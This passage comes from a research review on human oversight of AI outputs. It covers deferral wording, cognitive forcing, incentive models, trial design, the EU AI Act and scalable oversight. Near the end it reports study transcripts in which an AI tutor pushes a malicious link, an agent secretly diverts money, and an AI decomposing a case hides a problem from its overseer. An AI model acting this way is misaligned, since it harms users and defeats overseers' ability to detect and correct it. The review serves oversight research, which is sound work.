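Abstention can help only with errors that the AI's own score marks as doubtful. Bondi and colleagues' test set had about 150,000 images, and the system deferred on 1,297 of them. The accuracies they report imply that the AI would have been wrong on about 550 of the deferred images and was wrong on about 3,300 of the rest. Even a perfect reviewer of the deferred images would catch only about one in seven of the AI's errors.

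In the lending example, the AI makes 205 errors, 160 of them on applications it keeps. Widening the interval would send officers more of these errors, but also more files to review. Of the 160, 55 are at the two ends of the scale, where the AI is most confident and even calibrated scores don't show which verdicts are wrong. The lender could also send officers a random sample of the confident cases to measure the error rate, but officers would have to read many sound decisions for each mistake they found.

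People seem less willing to abstain and pass the file to a colleague after seeing the AI's confident verdict. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could leave unanswered, designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

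With language models, some of these errors come from how developers score them. As Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, widely used tests give no credit for declining to answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and an abstention earns nothing, so a developer who wants a high score has no reason to teach a model to abstain. Ravikumar wants tests to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If a right answer earned one point, an abstention none and a wrong answer lost *c* points, answering would pay only when

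chance of being right > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of four points, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

Training a model to reason at greater length can make it worse at abstaining. Ravikumar cites a test in which such training made models 24% worse on average, even in subjects the training had covered. That average comes from only two pairs of models, and he adds that later training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed systems.

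### Wording a deferral

People dislike hearing that an AI can't answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with some right answers, some wrong answers and, for most participants, some refusals. People were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. A developer who tunes a system to please its users may therefore train it not to abstain.

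Explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them when refusals were rare. Some refusals included a short explanation, either that the AI had not found enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. With two refusals in 18 questions, an explanation raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. People also rated the AI's remaining answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, so they did not take refusals as a sign that the AI was selective.

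*Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a similar split among users of an AI tool for research on development policy. When the tool lacks evidence, it briefly explains why it can't answer and suggests where else to look. One user found even an "I don't know" very useful, while another said getting that answer repeatedly would send them to Google.

These studies don't show which wording leads to the best decisions. Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy, and Jabbour and Wolczynski's teams each tried only one message. Bondi and colleagues' results support telling people that the AI has deferred without showing them its prediction. Jabbour and colleagues' results are a reason to note beside each blank that the case still needs a decision and that the blank is not a negative finding. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly split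 between the possible answers.

A lender could combine these in a notice such as: "The system has not assessed this applicant. This does not mean that the risk is low. About half of the applicants it leaves to officers repay their loans." The last sentence gives the officer a starting estimate, which a bare "No advice available" does not. The lender would have to update the proportion whenever the thresholds or the applicants change.

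## Timing, effort and skill compared with format

A notice that the AI has not assessed an applicant could work well for a loan officer with an hour to review the file but badly for one with five minutes. If so, a designer might do better to keep the format and change when the AI's output appears, how much work checking takes, or who does the checking.

### Making people think before they see the answer

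Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think a case through instead of relying on habit or first impressions. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice. People either answered on their own first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

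The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI got the first step wrong on a quarter of the meals. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| What people saw | Meals the AI got wrong | All meals |
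|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion and explanation with forcing | 27% | 57% |

With forcing, the catch rate more than tripled, although the AI's suggestions and explanations were the same. But people without AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. None of the three versions was significantly better than the others. Advice on request may have its own weakness, since participants in Giacchetta and colleagues' study followed the AI's label more often when they had asked for it.

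Forcing seems to have made people reject more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. The averages imply that on meals the AI got right, people were correct about 72% of the time with the ordinary display and 67% with forcing. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would have missed both effects.

Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which people who liked or trusted the system more tended to catch fewer of its errors. This is a correlation, and people who trust AI for other reasons would also catch fewer errors. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 on average and the ordinary displays 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

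People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more from forcing, at least on the full task of choosing both ingredients. On meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised their accuracy from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups became much better at the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove.

### Explanations and forcing in a diabetes task

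*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared explanations with several kinds of forcing. Its 108 participants judged 20 pairs of meals, choosing the meal in each pair that was better for the blood sugar of someone with type 2 diabetes. They first chose alone. They then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer. Finally, they received one of six aids and could change their answer again.

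Two of the aids were explanations, one giving written reasons for the AI's choice and the other labelling the foods in the pictures. The researchers class the other four as cognitive forcing. These were confidence figures for the AI and the participant, a prompt for participants to enter their own estimates of both, a set of questions to encourage reflection, and a chart of how often the AI and the participant had been right so far.

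Everyone chose a meal before seeing the AI's choice, but this gave them limited protection against its mistakes. The AI was wrong in 486 cases, and people had first chosen the right meal in 203 of them. They abandoned it in 94 of those 203 cases (46%) after seeing the AI's choice. People corrected only 19 of the 283 wrong first choices.

| | Right before seeing the AI's choice | Right after seeing it |
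|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (486 cases) | 42% | 26% |
| AI right (1,674 cases) | 71% | 80% |
| All cases | 65% | 68% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, but it fell sharply in the cases where oversight mattered. No group saw the AI's choice before making an initial decision, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse without one.

Of the six aids, the confidence figures have the clearest evidence of improving accuracy. Entering confidence estimates and answering reflective questions had no significant effect. The paper is inconsistent about which explanations helped. According to its abstract, the written reasons did, but according to its results section, the labelled pictures did. Each aid had only 18 users, and the tests compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, so a significant result for one aid and not for another doesn't show that the first worked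 better.

Whether the confidence figures count as forcing is also debatable. Buçinca and colleagues treated a confidence figure as part of an ordinary display, and by that definition the most successful aid was a change of format. The figure for the participant came from a language model that had been given the right answer, which a real system would not have.

### When checking is worth the time

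Forcing makes people put more work into every case, including the many that the AI gets right. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > k

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that the check corrects the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and k is the cost of the check.

Suppose checking a loan file takes ten minutes and costs the lender $6 in wages. If a check catches half of the AI's errors and each uncaught error costs $1,000, checking saves money when the AI is wrong on more than 1.2% of files.

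The officer's own calculation is different, because the officer doesn't bear the $1,000 loss. If careful checking feels like $2 more effort than clicking "accept", and the lender pays a bonus for each correct decision, the bonus has to exceed $2 ÷ (p × 0.5) before checking is worth the officer's effort.

| AI's error rate | Average loss a check prevents | Bonus needed per correct decision |
|---|---|---|
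| 20% | $100 | $20 |
| 5% | $25 | $80 |
| 1% | $5 | $400 |

At a 5% error rate, the lender would pay $6 in wages to prevent an average loss of $25. But it can't afford an $80 bonus, which it would have to pay on nearly every file because the AI is usually right.

In a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational organisation might respond by delaying the new system, relying on it completely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

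*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. This applies to a fixed payment per correct answer, even if the lender checks only a random sample of files. More complicated rules, such as bonuses that rise more steeply at high accuracy, might slow this growth but can't stop it. The proof assumes that pay never falls below zero, so a lender that could fine officers for mistakes might avoid the problem.

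Yin and colleagues propose planting some wrong AI outputs and paying a bonus only when people correct them. If one file in 20 had a planted error and officers who checked caught half of them, a bonus of just over $80 would justify the officer's $2 of effort per file. The bonuses would cost the lender an average of about $2 per file, however rarely the AI erred on its own. This works only if officers can't tell which errors were planted.

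### Missing rare errors despite paying attention

Even an overseer whose effort never drops should miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer. Under the signal detection formula for the best threshold, with equal stakes, an overseer with format B's sensitivity from the opening example should catch about 41% of errors when the AI is wrong on 20% of cases, 10% when it is wrong on 5%, and less than 1% when it is wrong on 1%. The overseer's ability to tell right from wrong outputs stays the same, but when errors are very rare, nearly every output that looks suspicious is right, so overriding it usually makes things worse.

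Psychologists have found a similar pattern in visual searches, such as checking luggage X-rays for weapons. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. A high miss rate may therefore reflect how rare errors are rather than laziness. If a missed error were 19 times as serious as a false override, the best policy at a 5% error rate would be to catch about 77% of errors and accept many more false overrides. The lender would have to tell its officers about this difference, because they may otherwise treat both mistakes as equally serious.

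People who rarely check also learn little about how often the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether professionals pay less attention when they use better AI. He hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that measured people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters had either no AI or one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or almost always right. Those with AI knew its accuracy. All of them practised with feedback on the first 12 applications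 and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

The table covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for time and correct decisions are the average without AI plus the estimated effect of each AI.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
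| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They did not open significantly more sections, so it is unclear what they did with the extra time.

The evidence is weak for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that the better AI led to worse decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The difference was borderline statistically significant on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence. The experiment shows more clearly that making the AI ten percentage points more accurate did not measurably improve recruiters' decisions. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done much better by accepting all of its recommendations.

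The 75% AI raised accuracy by about 3 points among recruiters who considered themselves highly experienced, and by less than half a point among the rest. With the near-perfect AI, the less experienced recruiters gained more, about 17 points compared with 11. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is wrong. These differences are uncertain because the analysis included only 49 less experienced recruiters, split among the four conditions. But they fit the mammography results, in which very experienced radiologists caught the most errors.

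### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence that format matters less than other factors. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores, with a small correction for sample size.

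People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the person was stronger (g = +0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People classified 55% of the hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still less accurate than the AI. They identified 81% of the birds in photographs correctly alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, choosing the overseer would be at least as important as choosing the display.

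Neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to these features and more to the type of task, the relative strength of the person and the AI, and how the two divide the work.

However, their analysis compared overall performance, not catch rates. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 4 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 8 points when the AI is wrong. Its overall effect is zero if the AI is right two-thirds of the time, a gain of 2.8 points if the AI is right 90% of the time, and a loss of 2 points if the AI is right half the time. The average effect across such experiments could be zero even if the explanation made people miss more errors in every one. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, written rationales raised laypeople's accuracy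 when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

The category "explanation" is also broad enough to include both a highlighted path that exposes a wrong exit from a maze and a vague paragraph that makes a wrong diagnosis sound convincing. The experiments differed in many other ways too, which can obscure the effect of any one feature.

An October 2026 update, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same overall pattern with generative AI. AI agents searched for studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

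This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. The gain could also come from people deferring more to a stronger AI. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants did.

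### What format can still change

Timing and format can have effects of similar size. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing raised the catch rate by 19 points without changing the AI's advice. Hiding the AI's reasoning and verdict made about the same difference in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The tasks were too different to rank the two approaches, and skill can alter the effect of either. For instance, the advantage of seeing evidence over having no help largely disappeared once raters had practised.

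Format can also lower the effort that checking takes (k in the formula for when checking is worthwhile) or raise the chance that checking succeeds (q), as the coloured path did in the maze experiment. Format can't change the loss from an error (L) or how much of that loss the officer bears.

A format that marks doubtful cases also changes p, the chance that a given verdict is wrong. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 files, and a label marks 100 files as doubtful, including 30 of the errors. The error rate among the marked files is 30%, so the bonus needed to make checking worth the officer's effort falls from $80 to about $13. Knowledge at Wharton reports that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Among the other 900 files, though, the error rate falls to 2.2% and the necessary bonus rises to $180, so the officer is even less likely to check the 20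 errors there carefully.

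## Testing a format before relying on it

Published experiments can't settle which display a particular lender should use, because the same format has helped people in one setting and harmed them in another. The lender has to try it on its own officers and files. Suppose it is choosing between a display with the AI's verdict and reasons and a display with only the evidence. A useful trial would go in this order:

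1. Fix the decision and the costliest mistake. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the mistake to watch is the AI recommending a loan that will default.
2. Have one group of officers judge the files with no AI at all.
3. Assign the other officers to the two displays at random, and use the same files and the same AI verdicts for both.
4. Include plenty of files on which the lender already knows the AI is wrong.
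5. Report results separately for the AI's right and wrong verdicts.
6. Repeat the trial with new files once the officers have had a few weeks of practice.

The group without AI is the easiest to leave out, but the lender needs it to interpret a low catch rate. Some borrowers default because they fall ill a year later, which no one could have predicted from the file. If officers without AI catch 60% of the bad loans and officers with a display catch 45%, the display is probably doing harm. If both groups catch 45%, the bad loans are just hard to spot from the files. The last step matters because practice can remove a display's advantage, as it did for Jain's fact-checkers.

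Past loans can supply the right answers, but only for applicants whom an officer or an earlier system approved. The trial will therefore provide little evidence about applicants the lender has always turned away.

### How many judgments a trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

wrong outputs judged per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

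The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For catch rates of 60% and 45%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 judgments of wrong outputs per group.

That figure assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. Some officers are better at catching errors than others, so ten judgments from one officer carry less information than one judgment from each of ten officers. To allow for this, multiply by

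1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong outputs each person judges and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With ten each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and the requirement rises to about 320.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Wrong outputs per group, one per person | Wrong outputs per group, ten per person | Officers per group at ten each |
|---|---|---|---|
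| 60% and 45% | 170 | 320 | 33 |
| 60% and 50% | 380 | 730 | 73 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 2,900 | 291 |

Giving each officer more errors to judge doesn't help much. With 20 each, the first comparison would still need 25 officers per group.

False overrides need a separate calculation. If each of the 33 officers also judges 30 correct verdicts, the trial will probably detect a rise in false overrides from 10% to 20%, but under the same assumptions it has only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise to 15%.

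The multiplier accounts for differences between people but not between files. If all 33 officers judge the same ten errors, the result may depend on something peculiar to those ten. It's safer to draw each officer's ten errors at random from a pool of a hundred or more.

### Why testers plant errors, and what planting does

If the AI is wrong on 5% of files, a group has to judge 3,400 files to encounter 170 errors. An officer who needs to see ten errors has to read 200 files, which takes 33 hours at ten minutes a file. If the lender raises the share of errors in the test to one in four, each officer needs only 40 files, which take less than seven hours.

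But raising the error rate from one file in twenty to one in four will probably raise the share of errors that officers catch, because people miss a larger share when errors are rare. A catch rate of 60% in the trial may well be 40% or less at work. The ranking of the two displays is more likely to carry over than the catch rates.

Planted errors can also be easier to catch than natural ones. A tester can either collect the AI's real mistakes or alter outputs that were right. Real mistakes keep their natural difficulty and include cases that confuse both people and the AI. Altered outputs are quicker to make, but if the display includes reasons, someone has to write reasons for the false verdict, and those reasons may be more or less convincing than the AI's own.

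A lender can check for both problems by continuing the test during officers' regular work. If officers review 1,000 applications a week, the lender could slip in 20 past applications on which the AI was wrong. This would hardly change how often errors occur and wouldn't affect any current applicant. At that rate, collecting 320 planted errors for each of two displays would take 32 weeks.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

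In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first worked without the AI, rating 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had secretly moved 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points. They kept 26 of these as valid errors, excluding those an expert couldn't have verified from the video.

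The experts noticed 44% of the planted errors, which means they rated their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21% of the time) than when it was right (17%).

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. An expert whose first rating was sound should keep it when the AI is wrong, so an unchanged rating isn't necessarily a failing. But an expert who never noticed the error might also keep their rating. We therefore can't tell from the 44% how many final ratings were right, or from the revision rate how many errors the experts noticed.

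A loan officer who doubts the AI's verdict may still have to override it to keep it from taking effect. Suppose officers doubt 44 of 100 wrong verdicts but override only 20. A clearer display won't do much for the 24 they doubted but didn't override, which they may have let through because an override needs a supervisor's signature. If officers doubt only 22 and override 20, the lender should work on the display. The lender can tell these cases apart only if its trial records both the officers' doubts and their final decisions. Asking about doubts may itself make officers check more carefully, so the lender could ask only half of them.

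The study also shows why a trial needs a group without AI. On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's output. Nobody rated the videos a second time without the AI, so a second look alone might have produced the same gain. A single researcher had also set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues built the reference from the experts' own first ratings, the gain shrank from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10.

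### Tests that give the wrong answer

Asking people whether they understand and trust a display takes much less work than counting the errors they catch. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared such shortcuts with real decisions. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. It explained its judgements with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

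In one experiment, people saw a meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, a stand-in for the decision that matters. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves after being shown the AI's recommendation. In the proxy task, people trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In the real task, they trusted and preferred ingredient lists, but recognised the AI's errors better with similar meals. A designer who had relied on a trust questionnaire after the real task would have chosen the worse display for catching errors.

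The proxy task probably gave misleading results because it forced people to study the explanation, which they may skip when making their own decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that even asking people to think aloud makes them try harder than they normally would. Stated trust is also easy to manipulate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

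Even a test that measures real decisions can mislead, because its length can affect the result. Many experiments on over-reliance give people 20 to 50 similar cases in a row. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked whether this was causing some of the over-reliance. Their 47 participants matched 50 short biographies to professions with an AI's help. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with one wrong AI prediction, to track over-reliance during the test.

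Among people who did all 50 biographies in one sitting, the fitted rate of over-reliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time they spent on each biography fell by more than half. Either fatigue or growing trust in an AI that was right four times out of five could explain this. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues had other participants do one block at a time, at least an hour apart. Over-reliance was no lower in this group, though it rose across blocks only among those who also saw explanations. The researchers leave the cause open because there were so few participants and some complained about the number of sessions.

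A lender can design a trial that accounts for this without knowing the cause. Officers who review 50 files a day should review 50 in the trial, but a doctor who consults an AI twice a day shouldn't be tested on 50 cases in a row. Reporting the catch rate for each block of cases would show whether a display works only for the first half hour.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will soon require many organisations to consider automation bias, but not to measure it. The Act classes credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk uses. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to stay aware that they may follow the system's output automatically or too readily, and to interpret that output correctly,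 taking into account the tools available for this. Both duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. It cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the new dates. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it weakened a separate duty on staff training by requiring companies to support their staff's AI literacy instead of ensuring it.

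A provider could meet the wording on awareness with a sentence in the manual and a banner reading "This system can make mistakes". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as only a requirement to notify. The evidence that awareness helps is thin. Adding "Verify" to every instruction made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator, and Dong's experts missed more than half of the planted errors after being told to verify and not copy.

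Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 more strictly. They argue that because it requires effective oversight, a provider should have to show that its measures reduce automation bias. Enforcing this would be difficult, since a single bad decision rarely proves that an overseer was biased, and in matters such as fair hiring the parties may disagree on the right answer. They also point out that the article mentions only over-reliance, which gives providers a reason to build displays that make people reject AI output too often. Reporting how many AI errors people catch, without how many correct outputs they wrongly override, would create the same incentive.

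Regulators could use a checklist or an experiment to test compliance with oversight requirements. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that regulators using checklists may certify oversight that doesn't work, while experiments need money and expertise, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Checklists are already appearing. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's technical requirements into guiding questions for recruitment systems.

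The standards could still require more. A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Both clauses fit on a single page, so there is little room to describe a trial design. DIN, the German standards body, took public comments on the draft until October 2026.

A proper trial would be a moderate expense for a large lender. Three groups of 33 officers, with each officer judging 40 files, would make 3,960 judgments and cost about $24,000 at $6 a file. A lender with four officers would have too few people to run it. Since Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, the provider could run the trial once and give every customer the catch rates and false overrides, along with a description of the officers and files used.

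## Overseeing systems more capable than the overseer

Most experiments on output formats use an AI that is only somewhat better than the people checking it. But developers increasingly want people to check work they could not have done themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. This is hard to study directly because experimenters who can't tell whether an output is right can't count the errors that people catch. So they use stand-ins, such as laypeople judging questions outside their expertise or a small AI model judging a larger one.

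The argument for applying the existing evidence on formats to more capable systems has four premises:

1. A format helps people catch errors when it makes checking an answer much easier than working it out.
2. More capable systems give answers that people would find harder to work out.
3. Some of those answers are still easy to check.
4. Nothing has shaped the answers to hide their flaws.

If all four premises are true, the right format could let people catch the errors of a system far more capable than they are. The maze experiment supports the first premise, since the highlighted path made a detectable difference only on the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve. But people sometimes skip even easy checks. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants accepted about 70% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations. The second premise is close to a definition of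 "more capable".

The third premise is true of some tasks and false of others. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 83 × 97 is right. If a system reports that no such pair exists for 8,053, one multiplication can't confirm that. Overseers often have to judge claims that something is absent, such as the claim that a program has no security flaw. A loan forecast is even harder to check, because no amount of work today will show whether the applicant will repay.

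### Adding people to a stronger AI

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured how much people could add to an AI that outperformed them on most tasks. It used 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering specialist knowledge, facts, long texts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model much less capable than current systems. The people were 420 online workers, who could search the web.

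The researchers set aside one dataset on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time. On the test questions from the other eight, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Sending people the questions on which the AI was least confident raised overall accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

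People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy at most. The actual routing achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions to hand over to people. On the deception transcripts, the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was no guide at all.

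The most that people can add to an AI by deciding some of its cases is:

AI's error rate × share of those errors that people would get right

Here the AI erred on about 31% of questions and people could get about 29% of those right, so they could add at most about 9 points. If a stronger AI erred on 5% of questions and people could still get 29% of those right, they could add at most 1.5 points. The 29% would probably fall too, because the questions the AI still missed would likely be hard for everyone.

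The researchers also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The other split each question into parts. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the results. The table shows how often the final answers were right on the 122 test questions.

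| Help given | AI right alone (46 questions) | AI wrong alone (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

When people had two AI suggestions to choose from, they did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had got right, and the 5-point rise on questions it had got wrong could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones only weakly. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

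Splitting questions into parts raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long stories, apparently because the parts directed attention to the relevant passages. It also rose on questions that required looking up several facts in turn. It fell from 50% to 8.3% on graduate-level science and to zero on all three deception datasets. These figures rest on few questions per dataset, but the transcripts show what went wrong.

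In one of them, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 parts covered topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of the parts was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An AI that divides up a case also decides what the overseer looks at, so it can hide a problem without giving any wrong answers.

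People could still help most with detecting deception. In the tutoring conversations, they noticed social manipulation, such as steering the user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats such as suspicious links. Dividing cases between people and the AI by type of threat might therefore work better than dividing them by confidence, but the researchers did not test this.

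### Critics that point to a flaw

A second AI can make checking easier by pointing to the flaw. A reviewer told that a program's loop skips the last item in a list can check that line in a minute, whereas confirming that the whole program has no bugs could take a day. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code this way. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it produced fewer of these false reports than it did alone.

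Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics, a result cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Oversight with critics could therefore become easier or harder as systems become more capable, depending on which effect grows faster.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker judge, using AI models in every role. A larger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a smaller model judged whether the answer was right. The proposer argued for its answer either alone or alongside a critic that could agree or disagree. The judges could see the whole problem and answer.

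The critic helped in three of five pairings of larger and smaller models. In those three, it cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many right answers the judge rejected. The gaps in ability were large. In one of those three pairings, the larger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles, while the judge could solve only 12.5%.

Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their objections. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less often once a critic was present. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence. Removing the rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique.

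These conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the judges weren't people. A developer can still test both conditions before giving a critic to human overseers. Overseers who check the critic's objections will waste time on false ones but can find real errors. If they defer to the critic instead, they are only relying on a different AI.

### Opposed arguments

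Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers, and a person or weaker AI picks the winner. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, the best way to win should be to argue for the truth.

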